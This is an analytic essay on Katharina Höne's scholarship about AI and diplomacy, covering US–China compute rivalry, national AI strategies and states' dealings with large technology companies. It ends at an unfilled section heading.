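# Katharina Höne on AI, geopolitics and shifts in international power

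## Höne's work and her three-part account of AI and diplomacy

Katharina Höne is a scholar of international relations who studies how digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), changes diplomacy. In part of her work, she examines whether AI shifts power between the United States and China, between governments and large technology companies, and between rich and poor countries. She took up this question early. According to the announcement of a January 2019 event at which she spoke, posted on her profile page at ITIF, an American technology think tank, "little sustained attention" had gone to AI's effect on international relations. Writers on diplomacy had by then spent some twenty years on email, websites and social media, mostly as new means of doing familiar work. AI raised a larger question, because a technology that matters to both economies and armed forces may also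 change which states are powerful. Höne has usually discussed this question only briefly, however, in texts about how diplomats do their jobs.

### Career and writings

Höne holds a master's degree in diplomatic studies from Leicester and a doctorate in international relations theory from Aberystwyth. She then taught and did research at DiploFoundation (Diplo), where she became Director of Research and held the post until July 2023. Diplo is a non-profit that the governments of Malta and Switzerland set up in 2002. It trains diplomats and officials, many from developing countries, in subjects including negotiation, cybersecurity and AI. Its mission is to increase "the power of small and developing states to influence their own futures", according to *DiploFoundation*, a profile on Digital Watch, a site that Diplo runs. By the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Diplo's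 alumni network had more than 7,850 members in 208 countries and territories, and Malta was funding scholarships for applicants from developing countries, with a separate fund for small states.

Höne's employer and clients probably explain much of her work's focus. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's biography page, *Katharina Höne*, lists research, training and talks for the African Union, the European Union's diplomatic service, Swiss government bodies and the foreign ministries of Finland, Namibia and South Africa. A ministry that commissions a study of AI wants to know what to do about it, so great-power rivalry is background in such a study. Her employer's purpose is to strengthen small states, which gives it good reason to ask who falls behind.

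Höne now works at DLR Projektträger, a German service organisation. DLR's *Research funding & knowledge management* describes it as helping clients turn research findings into practical use. Her main subject there is science diplomacy, where international research and foreign policy meet. DLR Projektträger's *Developing strategies for resilient scientific cooperation worldwide* is a joint interview that looks back on a conference of December 2025. In it, Höne discusses scientific advice to governments, joint training for researchers and officials, and tech diplomacy, the dealings between states and large technology companies. Her colleague Maria Josten is the one who raises AI.

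Höne sets out her account of AI and power mainly in four texts. The oldest is *Mapping the Challenges and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence for the Conduct of Diplomacy*, a report that the Finnish foreign ministry commissioned from Diplo. Over 150 diplomats, officials, researchers and journalists attended its launch on 28 January 2019 (Höne and Chivot, 2019, *Event Recap*). Höne wrote chapters 1 and 2, most of chapter 3 and the conclusion. Her co-authors Hibbard and Maciel wrote chapter 4, so it is not evidence of her own views.

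In 2021 she and Jovan Kurbalija, Diplo's executive director, published *The Era of Digital Foreign Policy* in a Peruvian foreign-policy journal. They argue for digital foreign policy, their term for a country's coordinated approach to digital issues across its whole foreign policy. AI is one of many examples in the article, and they don't specify who wrote which parts. She states her own position most directly in *I would hope that the future of digital diplomacy is less naïve*, an interview with the Brazilian journal CEBRI-Journal dated 10 September 2023. She answered in writing, so her hedges are deliberate.

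The latest of the four texts, *Sharing the Same Playground?*, is a research article in the journal Global Policy. The website science-diplomacy.eu describes it as a study of how diplomats from six countries, including Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, frame their relationship with multinational technology companies. *Studying Tech Diplomacy* (Bjola and Kornprobst, 2025) introduces the special issue it belongs to. Of the four texts, only the 2019 report is entirely about AI.

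### Topic, tool and environment

Höne distinguishes three ways in which AI relates to diplomacy. AI is a topic when diplomats negotiate about it. Her examples include the talks between government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without a human decision at that moment. AI is a tool when diplomats use it in their work, as when a consulate uses a chatbot to answer questions from the public. AI is part of the environment of diplomacy when it changes the balance of power around diplomats, including those who never negotiate about it or use it. Her example is the competition between the United States and China to lead in the technology, the "so-called AI arms race".

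In the CEBRI-Journal interview, Höne credits the scheme to Kurbalija, who devised it to think about diplomacy and digital technology in general. The 2021 article uses the same three headings, with the word "digital" where the interview has "AI". Its first example of a changed environment is the network of fibre-optic cables that carries the world's data, and its second is the AI arms race, again with "so-called" in front. An undated Diplo essay on the field's confusing vocabulary divides the subject in the same way. The typology is therefore Diplo's own framework, which the 2019 report applied to AI.

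Others soon took up the account, including Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford and restated it in October 2019 in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He read Höne's report as a response to the practical complaint that people discussing AI and foreign policy often used their terms loosely, so that one speaker might mean arms control where another meant office software. Höne calls the scheme only "a very broad orientation" for people beginning to think about the subject.

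Of the three headings, only environment is about changes in countries' relative positions, so Höne's claims about power fall there. Topic and tool describe things that diplomats do. A country can send experts to the LAWS talks or put a chatbot on a consulate's website without changing its position relative to its neighbours. In the interview, Höne makes two claims about power: that the US–China competition illustrates "the potential geopolitical shifts that AI tools could trigger", and that AI might widen the digital divide, the gap between those who can build, use and benefit from digital technology and those who cannot.

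She presents both as possibilities, using "could" and "might", and in that answer she does not say how to measure power or explain how a lead in AI turns into influence over other states. Bjola's paraphrase of the 2019 report makes the stronger claim that AI may prove the "defining technology of our time" and so could reshape the foundation of the international order, but this is also conjecture. The typology classifies the claim that AI shifts power but gives no reasons to believe it.

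Höne cautions that "the categories are very much related in practice". She does not explain how in that answer, but a later one contains an example. She warns that as AI tools become more important in the economy and in foreign policy, countries with less capacity to develop and deploy them risk falling further behind. Here a difference in tools changes the environment. She then suggests that an international AI agency, which the UN Secretary-General and others had proposed, might take on the problem, which would also make it a topic for negotiation.

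The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a December 2025 report addressed to the US State Department, makes the same link between tool and environment from the position of a great power. It predicts that over five years AI will shorten reaction times and reduce "the influence of any foreign service that lags behind". If that is right, a ministry's choice of office software also affects its country's international standing. Writing about digital technology as a whole, Kurbalija and Höne conclude that a ministry gains from the scheme only if it handles the three areas together rather than giving each to a separate department.

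Large technology companies fit the scheme less well. Their rise is a shift in power, which should place them under "environment". But Kurbalija and Höne illustrate that heading with cables and two states, and introduce the companies several pages later as new actors that diplomats must deal with. In the interview, the companies also come up in response to a question about social media and foreign ministries. The typology can accommodate them, but Höne developed her thinking about corporate power mostly outside it.

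### Technology is not neutral

In the interview, Höne sets out the premise about technology that underlies this account. She starts from the familiar idea that any tool can serve good or bad purposes. A hammer can build or destroy, and which of these is good depends on one's point of view. Social media posts can bring people together or spread hatred. Taken alone, these examples would make the user solely responsible for whether a technology does good or harm. She then quotes the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg: "technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral."

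Höne explains the dictum by pointing out that people make many decisions at each step of building and deploying an AI tool, and that some of these decisions have far-reaching political and social consequences. For instance, people choose the data, what the system should optimise and where to use it. A diplomat's good intentions in using the finished tool cannot undo much of what was decided earlier. Höne therefore wants the discussion of opportunities and risks to begin with those earlier decisions, and wants people and institutions to take responsibility for them "in their respective capacities".

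That last phrase spreads responsibility over developers, buyers, regulators and users without specifying how much falls to each, or what should happen when a company in one country makes the decisions and a ministry in another has to deal with the results. This would be a serious gap in a theory of responsibility, but the phrase is more useful as a working rule for foreign ministries, because officials who follow it would ask how a system came to be the way it is before adopting it.

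Höne uses social media as a historical example. She recalls that in the 2000s and early 2010s many people expected it to improve lives, and pointed to the protesters of the Arab Spring. Foreign ministries felt they were late and hurried to open accounts. Serious discussion of the algorithms that determine what users see began only after the mid-2010s, with the "tech-lash", her term for the realisation that large technology companies had gathered great power and that their products were doing harm. She asks why diplomats have such conversations "so late in the game". The interview's title comes from her hope that digital diplomacy will become less naïve, with diplomats starting these conversations earlier for AI.

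The premise also bears on power between states, though Höne does not develop the connection. If an AI tool reflects its makers' decisions, a country that imports the tool imports those decisions too. This dependence would exist even if every country had equally good access to the products. Her advice to young diplomats is consistent with the premise. She recommends what she calls critical literacy, which means understanding a technology well enough to question it, see the power relations around it and judge its possible harms. She has much less confidence in skill with any particular product, and doubts that learning to write good chatbot prompts will secure anyone's career.

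### The assumption that AI is specialised

The 2019 report assumed that all AI in use was specialised, with each system serving one kind of task, and that general AI, able to do the range of intellectual work that a person can, was not in sight. This was a common view at the time. In his Elcano Royal Institute paper, Bjola classed even Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's self-driving prototypes as narrow AI and called stronger forms "merely theoretical constructs at this time". One of his examples of a diplomatic tool was IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor, which answered negotiators' questions about rules of origin, the criteria that determine which country a product counts as coming from. It could save a team days or weeks of work on that subject, but a consul would have needed a different system to deal with a backlog of visa applications.

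Bjola did acknowledge that things might change soon. He cited a survey in which machine-learning researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. The researchers gave it a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years.

The assumption no longer holds. Current systems are language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and take instructions in ordinary language. A single model can do jobs that needed separate programs in 2019. According to the Belfer Center, by the end of 2025 AI was drafting speeches, analysing raw video of Security Council debates, sorting consular email and picking up early signs of conflict, and it could simulate negotiations. DiploFoundation, Höne's former employer, reports that its own use of AI moved from pilot projects to routine work in 2024, with language-model assistants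 used in teaching, policy analysis and reporting from diplomatic events. The strongest models of 2026 can do even more, and foreign ministries can no longer leave general AI out of their planning.

Changes in AI since 2019 mainly weaken Höne's account of AI as a tool. Any judgement in the 2019 report about which diplomatic tasks suit a machine, or what a machine cannot do, rests on an older picture of AI and needs checking against present systems. Her view that technology is not neutral does not depend on that picture. If anything, it matters more now, because the decisions made in building a general model affect every task people use it for.

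Her claims about the environment also still hold, with some changes. When AI consisted of specialised systems, a country could hope to lead in one application while trailing in others. General models concentrate the advantage in the few places that can train them, which favours the United States and China. They also make AI easier to use for those who could never build it. At a Diplo event in Geneva in December 2024, diplomats and training directors discussed AI as a support for smaller missions in particular. ChatGPT had been public for most of a year when Höne gave her 2023 interview, and nothing she said there about the rivalry or the digital divide depended on AI remaining specialised.

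## National AI strategies and the rivalry between the United States and China

In chapter 2 of the 2019 report, Höne compares national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set goals and measures for developing and using AI. From these she concludes that every country except the United States and China must cooperate, because AI needs large amounts of data and only those two have enough to develop it alone. This conclusion is her own, although much of the chapter reports what governments had written about themselves.

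### The strategies of 2017 and 2018

Höne warns that the strategies are only partly comparable, and they are different kinds of document. China's plan of July 2017 came from the State Council, the country's cabinet. The main French text was a March 2018 report to the prime minister by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. India's was a discussion paper by NITI Aayog, a government think tank, and Finland's came from a steering group that the economy minister had appointed. The German cabinet adopted a strategy in November 2018 and promised about three billion euros for it. Some of these texts committed a government and others only advised one, so differences between them may reflect who wrote them more than how the countries differ.

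The United States had no national AI strategy when the report came out. Two weeks later, on 11 February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. Yet the country already had the strongest AI industry, which suggests that national strategies are better evidence of what governments wanted than of what they could do.

The State Council set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council counted the country's huge stock of data among its advantages. Villani saw Europe at a disadvantage in data, because American and Chinese companies captured most of the value in the data that Europeans produced. He therefore put data policy at the front of his report and treated it as a matter of sovereignty. He wanted public authorities to make more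 data available for common use and France to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence.

The other three governments had narrower aims. Finland, with five and a half million people, wanted to lead in applying AI. The German government wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a mark of quality and planned joint research with France. NITI Aayog looked for uses in healthcare, farming and education, and hoped that systems that worked in India would suit other developing countries. From these documents, Höne singles out data as a subject because the AI of the time required it.

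### The data argument

Höne's argument begins with machine learning's need for data. A system finds patterns in examples and usually becomes more accurate as the number of examples grows, so developers need large data sets. Most countries hold too little data to supply them, and Höne includes Germany among these, although it has more than 80 million people and Europe's largest economy. These countries can keep up only by working with others, while the United States and China can go ahead alone.

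Höne's argument is weak on what it means for a country to "hold" data. India's population would place it alongside the United States and China, but NITI Aayog named the lack of usable data as one of India's main obstacles. American companies collect data from users on nearly every continent, so the American advantage has little to do with the size of the American population. A country holds data in the relevant sense when companies or public bodies under its control collect them in a form that developers can use. The argument is therefore partly about who owns the large online platforms.

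Different kinds of data are also useful for different purposes. Records of mobile payments in Shanghai do not help diagnose patients in Helsinki, so the total amount of data a country has is a poor guide to its prospects in any one field.

In 2019, many people believed that access to data would give China an advantage in AI. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, recall that Andrew Yang, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, told a televised debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". He cited China's access to vast amounts of data and its spending on research. Höne starts from a similar premise but argues for cooperation.

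Two speakers at the launch of her report, whose remarks Höne and Chivot recorded, raised difficulties for that case. Maaike Verbruggen, a doctoral researcher on international security, warned that countries might sometimes use data privacy as an excuse to withhold data and keep a competitive advantage. If data are as valuable as Höne's argument implies, governments have a motive to hoard them. Michael Street, who headed innovation and data science at a NATO agency, described data poisoning, in which an adversary who knows which data someone relies on manipulates those data. A country that pools data with others has to trust its partners' sources as well as its own. Neither point refutes Höne, but both mean that a shortage of data does not by itself produce cooperation.

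### Economic and military competition

Höne expects early adopters of AI to gain an economic head start. One reason is that a company with a good product attracts users, whose activity yields data for improving the product further. Latecomers then face competitors who improve faster than they do. This can make an early lead last, though it may fade within a few years where other companies can buy data or copy methods.

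Höne considers the possibility that AI will give one side a military advantage that its opponents cannot match. She discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and says that the balance of power could shift, but she does not specify by how much or in what way.

At the launch panel, Street expected AI to change the speed of military decisions. Richard Stirling, who ran the consultancy Oxford Insights, agreed that AI would matter most in war through autonomous weapons, but he also pointed to logistics, where AI can help get equipment to the right place at the right time. Such uses may look much like ordinary data analysis, and people debating killer robots can easily overlook them. Stirling called AI a power amplifier. He thought it could make countries more equal or entrench the imbalance between those that produce AI and those that only consume it.

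Verbruggen disagreed about the scale of the change. She accepted that AI makes some operations faster and keeps soldiers out of dangerous places, and that countries with less military AI might face new kinds of risk. But she saw clear obstacles to further militarisation and expected neither a revolution nor a major shift in the balance of power any time soon. This directly challenges the possibility that Höne raises. Military spending on AI has grown since. A Belfer Center report on AI in defence cites estimates that it doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. Those figures show that governments expect a benefit, but they don't settle the disagreement, because if rivals all spend more, their relative positions may stay the same.

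Höne later argued in *An Algorithm for Peace?* (2022), a commentary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, that anyone who considers AI in conflict only in terms of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) sees "one side of the coin". The other side is peace mediation, in which an impartial third party helps the sides in a conflict reach an agreement. Her main example comes from Uganda, where many people follow public affairs by radio. A mediation team could not monitor all the stations and languages, so UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation initiative, built a pilot system that filtered broadcasts, turned speech into text and analysed it. Researchers could then learn what people were saying about refugees from South Sudan, natural disasters or health services. She also mentions a large online consultation that a UN team held with people in Yemen in 2020.

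She is cautious about these tools. All of them were pilots or proofs of concept, no mediator yet used them routinely, and she calls the dangers of LAWS "all too real". She also doubts that people in a conflict will trust an AI tool without extra effort by the mediator. But she suggests that the parties might build trust in each other by jointly developing a system to monitor a ceasefire or other agreement. She says little in the commentary about which states gain power from AI, but her answer to great-power rivalry is similar, that rivals should build things together.

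### The phrase "AI arms race"

In the CEBRI-Journal interview, Höne gives one reason for calling the AI arms race "so-called": the phrase suggests a "big systems conflict" between two powers, when AI may also leave many other countries further behind. The phrase also fits AI badly because in an arms race, two states build weapons in response to each other, and each state's weapons lose value as the other catches up. A diagnostic tool in an Ohio hospital is no less useful when a hospital in Wuhan gets one too. Verbruggen made this point at the launch, saying that AI is not a zero-sum game, especially in the economy.

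Her stronger objection was that talk of an arms race could be self-fulfilling. If officials in Washington believe China is racing, they speed up their own programmes, and officials in Beijing then see a race and do the same. Verbruggen thought competition between powers was already accelerating technological development in this way, because military capability remains a strong symbol of power. Thinking about security dilemmas and acceptable military uses of AI was moving more slowly.

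Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, argue that the arms-race metaphor misrepresents how AI development works, and they prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". Their term drops the reference to weapons but still implies that someone wins. Pascal and Hwang recommend that the United States combine competition with cooperation, which they argue would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach.

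Höne proposes research across borders as an alternative, on the model of science diplomacy. She points to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone, and during the Cold War its scientists also worked with Soviet institutes. CERN shows that governments can run an expensive scientific project together for decades. But its founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public. AI research has immediate military and commercial value, so the United States and China would give up much more by accepting such terms than CERN's founding governments did in 1954.

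### From data to computing power

Since 2019, computing power has replaced data as the input that most clearly separates countries. Language model developers rely heavily on text from the open internet, which companies in both Hangzhou and San Francisco can collect, but far fewer companies can obtain the chips to train a leading model. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, developers have increased the computing power behind the most notable models about fourfold a year since 2010. The largest systems contain over 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. The United States had about 75% of the total performance in that data set and China about 15%, while Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had marginal shares.

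Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

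In its directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the research group Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 81,000 "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert other chips into this unit by dividing their peak number of operations per second by that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. On this measure, Colossus 2 must have more than a million. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028, only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity. Peak speed probably also overstates how useful the Chinese chips are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

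Figures on chip production support the same conclusion as the single data centre, which cannot represent a whole country on its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei produces about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a much wider gap, with even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 leaving it below half of Nvidia's output. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but Huawei is far behind on either.

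American export controls are a large part of the explanation, because they limit Huawei's access to advanced manufacturing and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In a longer study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The gap in usable memory should narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more memory. Over the same years, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, so Huawei's main difficulty will start to shift from memory supply to the performance of each chip.

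China has an advantage in electricity, which data centres need in enormous quantities. Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that its construction of new power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States. In 2019, people commonly named data as China's great advantage. Electricity has now taken its place, but it helps only if a country can also get chips.

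### Why Chinese models remain close

China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best AI models trail the leading American ones by only months. These Chinese models are also the best open-weight models, meaning those whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do well in translation, coding and customer service, though American systems are still better at the frontier. It describes an asymmetric competition in which the United States may dominate advanced AI services while China leads in large-scale industrial use. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have also begun to run popular models and power some training.

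Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies have also used American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a commentator's newsletter, lists three American sources of their progress: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and the answers of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news item that draws on the South China Morning Post, puts the rented computing capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

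This evidence changes the argument about data. Data still matter, but the valuable data in Parekh's third case are the outputs of American models, not the payment records and other data from daily life that seemed to favour China in 2019. The supply of these outputs is also insecure. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to close all three routes at once.

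American policy can also increase China's computing power. The United States has allowed limited exports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes looser controls, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Later events seem to strengthen Verbruggen's warning that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. The White House titled its July 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race*, and Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, has become central to China's effort to do without American chips. Such talk cannot be the only cause of the rivalry, since China set its goal for 2030 well before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. Her forecast of no major shift in the balance of power has also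 held up so far, at least between these two countries, as the United States led in 2019 and still does.

### What survives of Höne's conclusion

Höne's division between the two leading powers and everyone else still holds now that the focus has shifted from data to computing power, and if anything it is sharper. Germany could hope to get more data by digitising its hospitals and factories, but it cannot get a hundred thousand advanced chips that way. Her claim that even a large European economy needs partners is therefore better supported today than it was in 2019.

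The claim that the United States and China can act alone has proved less accurate. China has depended on foreign chips, data centres and models. The United States is in a stronger position, but it is not self-sufficient either. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes the most advanced ones mainly in Taiwan and needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. The distinctive power of the United States is its ability to deny others access to this supply chain, which a comparison of how much data each country holds could not have revealed.

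Sharing computing power also requires a different kind of cooperation from sharing data. Countries that pool data keep their own copies, so they give up little besides secrecy and privacy. But chips that one team is using to train a model are unavailable to other teams, so partners who share a supercomputer must agree on who pays, where it stands and who gets how many hours. CERN's members have made such decisions about their accelerators for seventy years, so Höne's example of CERN suits a shortage of chips better than the shortage of data she had in mind. A shared laboratory is less promising as a remedy for the rivalry itself, because the United States and China have the most computing power and therefore the least need to share it. It would be more likely to bring together countries such as Germany, France and Finland.

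## Foreign ministries and the power of technology companies

Companies build and run the leading AI models, so a government that wants influence over AI has to deal with them as well as with other governments. In a 2021 article, Höne and Kurbalija argue that diplomats must take the power of these companies into account. Höne's later article, *Sharing the Same Playground?*, is entirely about the relationship between diplomats and these companies.

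### Five digital foreign policy strategies

When Kurbalija and Höne wrote, only Australia, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had published comprehensive digital foreign policy strategies. Kurbalija and Höne counted how often certain terms occur in the five documents and read them for common themes. The table gives their counts for AI, with a rate per 10,000 words because the documents differ greatly in length.

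| Strategy | Total words | Mentions of AI | Mentions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (2021) | 23,213 | 22 | 9.5 |
| Denmark (2021) | 4,051 | 1 | 2.5 |
| France (2017) | 18,177 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Netherlands (2019) | 10,753 | 19 | 17.7 |
| Switzerland (2020) | 23,285 | 53 | 22.8 |

Switzerland ranks first and Denmark last on either measure, but adjusting for document length changes the order of the countries between them. Australia's document mentions AI slightly more often than the Dutch one but is more than twice as long, so AI takes up a larger share of the Dutch text. The French figure is probably low partly because France published its strategy the year before Villani's report on AI.

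Such counts roughly show what a ministry chose to write about. The Australian strategy uses "security" 165 times and terms for data and privacy 27 times, while the Swiss one uses them 45 and 135 times. Such large differences are unlikely to be accidents of wording. But the counts do not show whether a government sees AI as a threat or an opportunity, or whether it covers AI in another document. Denmark's single mention of AI is especially misleading, because its strategy is largely about the companies that develop AI and uses "tech" 77 times. Counts can also conflict with a reading of the full text. France's strategy uses "cooperation" least for its length, about 14 times per 10,000 words compared with Denmark's 40, yet Kurbalija and Höne find that it strongly emphasises a common European approach.

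Their main finding from the texts is that all five countries try to balance competition and cooperation. France wants to strengthen the influence and security of "French digital players", and Switzerland wants a higher profile in digital governance. The Danish strategy mentions competition between the United States and China. All five countries also call for work through international organisations.

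This finding is correct but not very surprising, since few foreign ministries would publish a strategy that rejected either. The choice of partners is more informative. France looks to the European Union, while Australia looks to its Pacific neighbours and the Quad Tech Network, which links it to India, Japan and the United States. Many observers see the Quad as a counterweight to China, so Australia's cooperation with its other members is partly a way of competing with China.

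### Money, users and infrastructure

Kurbalija and Höne cite technology companies' role in running digital infrastructure, and their wealth, as evidence of their power. Writing in a Peruvian journal, they compare Apple's market value, which reached $2.5 trillion in October 2021, with the gross domestic product (GDP) of all Latin America and the Caribbean, which was $4.7 trillion in 2020. The two figures measure different things, like the price of one family's house and another family's annual income. Market value is the price of all a company's shares at one moment, and it includes profits that investors expect many years from now. GDP is the value of what a region produces in a year.

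A fairer comparison uses two annual flows, such as profit and GDP. Apple made a profit of about $95 billion in its 2021 financial year, or 2% of the region's GDP. GDP also includes wages, so Apple's full contribution on the same basis would be somewhat larger, but still only a few per cent. Market value matters in other ways, because a company with expensive shares can buy rivals and raise money easily, but it doesn't show that Apple is half as powerful as a continent. Comparisons of market value with GDP remain popular. A text from ASERI (2025), a graduate school in Milan, compares the $18 trillion market value of the ten largest technology companies with China's GDP.

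Kurbalija and Höne's next example is Meta, which had almost three billion Facebook users in 2021. They call its influence "social power", because the company can observe people's behaviour and change it through its decisions. This is a better argument than the one about Apple. Meta's ranking of posts affects what a large part of humanity reads, and no foreign ministry can do anything similar, although Meta cannot tax or imprison its users and they are free to leave.

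They give infrastructure only a sentence, although it may be the strongest argument of the three. A government that keeps its records on a company's servers cannot move them in a week. Dependence is often greater with AI, because the most capable models usually run in the developer's or a partner's data centres, and the developer can change the model or cut off access at any time.

Kurbalija and Höne also observe that companies have begun to act more like diplomats. Microsoft, for example, opened an office in New York to work with the United Nations. They describe a shift from lobbying to longer-term participation in diplomacy, but lobbying has continued. *Digital Sovereigns Big Tech and Nation-State Influence* (2025) recounts accusations that Google, Meta and Amazon used smaller front organisations to influence the European Parliament on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.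 If the accusations are true, the companies were willing to mislead lawmakers, and the effort they made suggests that they could not simply ignore the laws.

### Tech ambassadors

Some governments responded to the rise of technology companies by appointing tech ambassadors, diplomats whose work includes dealing with the industry. Denmark and Australia appointed the first in 2017. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is Tech Diplomacy?* cites a count of 19 tech diplomats worldwide in 2022, and by 2025 Bjola and Kornprobst put the number of countries with such diplomats at more than two dozen. Germany, Finland and Estonia have their envoys concentrate on cybersecurity and international rules, while Austria, Israel and Saudi Arabia use theirs more to build business links with Silicon Valley.

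Höne supports the practice. In her CEBRI-Journal interview, she says that conversations with technology companies about cybersecurity, online content and new technologies "need to intensify" and should cover the values behind the technology. This follows from her view that people make political decisions when they design a system. If many of those people work for companies, diplomats who speak only to other governments will not reach them.

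Tech ambassadors are weaker evidence of corporate power than they may seem, because governments have long sent trade officials to important industrial regions without regarding the companies there as rivals to the state. Treating a company as a diplomatic counterpart is more unusual, and is the subject of Höne's later article.

### The recognition game

In *Sharing the Same Playground?*, Höne examines the strategies of Australia, Denmark, Germany, Malta, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, together with the views of people who practise tech diplomacy. According to the summary on science-diplomacy.eu, she asks whether these sources frame technology companies in new ways. She cautions that scholars have written about "new diplomatic actors" since at least the 1990s, so the presence of companies in diplomacy does not prove that anything has changed.

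Höne finds that diplomats frame the relationship between states and technology companies in a range of ways. At one end, they place companies within the established multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, civil society and experts all take part in governance. This model became prominent in internet policy through two UN summits in 2003 and 2005. Google, for example, might attend a meeting on internet policy alongside a human rights group and a university, each with a recognised interest in the outcome. At the other end, diplomats suggest that the relationship between states and companies has changed. Höne calls this "tech diplomacy beyond established multistakeholderism" and sees it as one attempt to deal with the companies' growing power.

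Höne proposes understanding the change as a "recognition game" between diplomats and companies. In international relations, recognition means accepting that another party has a certain standing. A new state needs it from existing states before it can exchange ambassadors or join most organisations. Companies can exist without recognition, but they can gain from it. When a government sends an ambassador to a company, it treats the company as more than a business under its laws. The ministry, in turn, needs senior executives to meet its ambassador, who otherwise has little to do. Companies in Silicon Valley have sometimes given visiting diplomats a second-rank reception, which suggests that they can withhold recognition too.

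Denmark's first tech ambassador, Casper Klynge, called the large American companies "de facto foreign policy actors" and proposed treating them as if they were states. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation explainer, this goes beyond the original multistakeholder idea. The Danish foreign ministry uses similar reasoning on its page *Updating diplomacy*, which compares the companies' user numbers with the populations of countries.

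Denmark's strategy for 2021 to 2023 was more conventional. It treated companies as partners with duties and relied on alliances for most of Denmark's influence. According to Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021), Denmark wanted to work with like-minded countries, companies and organisations, influence technology policy through the EU, and have NATO treat technology as a critical factor in security. It also called on companies to develop technology responsibly.

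The office has had some success in bringing other governments together. Denmark's foreign ministry says that it leads the global network of cyber and tech ambassadors with Australia, and that more than 30 countries attend an annual retreat. These figures reflect Denmark's standing among diplomats, but they don't show that any company has changed a product because Denmark asked. Klynge, Denmark's first tech ambassador, left for a senior government-affairs post at Microsoft in 2020, so the company gained his experience.

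Bjola and Kornprobst, who edited the special issue, read Höne's article as showing a move from narrower, state-driven approaches in internet governance to broader "polylateral" ones, in which states deal with many kinds of non-state actor. This reading does not fit easily with the range of frames. Multistakeholder governance already included companies, civil society and experts, so it was hardly narrow. A ministry that goes further and gives companies a status close to that of states may end up dealing with fewer kinds of actor, because it sends no ambassadors to human rights groups or universities. Tech diplomacy can therefore strengthen companies' position even when a government adopts it to restrain them.

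The editors also make a stronger claim of their own, that large technology companies have far more technological expertise than most states. They say this expertise makes the companies more powerful than most states, and that the great powers of the future may not all be states. The claim about expertise is easy to believe, at least for AI, since few governments could train a leading model. It is less clear that expertise gives the companies more power than states. A regulator can close a bank, for example, even though the bank usually understands its own trading better than the regulator does.

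Höne's article studies how diplomats talk, so it does not settle this point. A diplomat may describe Google as an equal because it is one, or because the description makes the diplomat's job sound more important. ISIS Malaysia's *Rethinking tech diplomacy for small and medium powers* (2026), a think-tank commentary, argues against engaging these companies as geopolitical equals, though it calls the instinct to do so understandable. Finding out which side has more power requires looking at a case in which a government and a company wanted different things.

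### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

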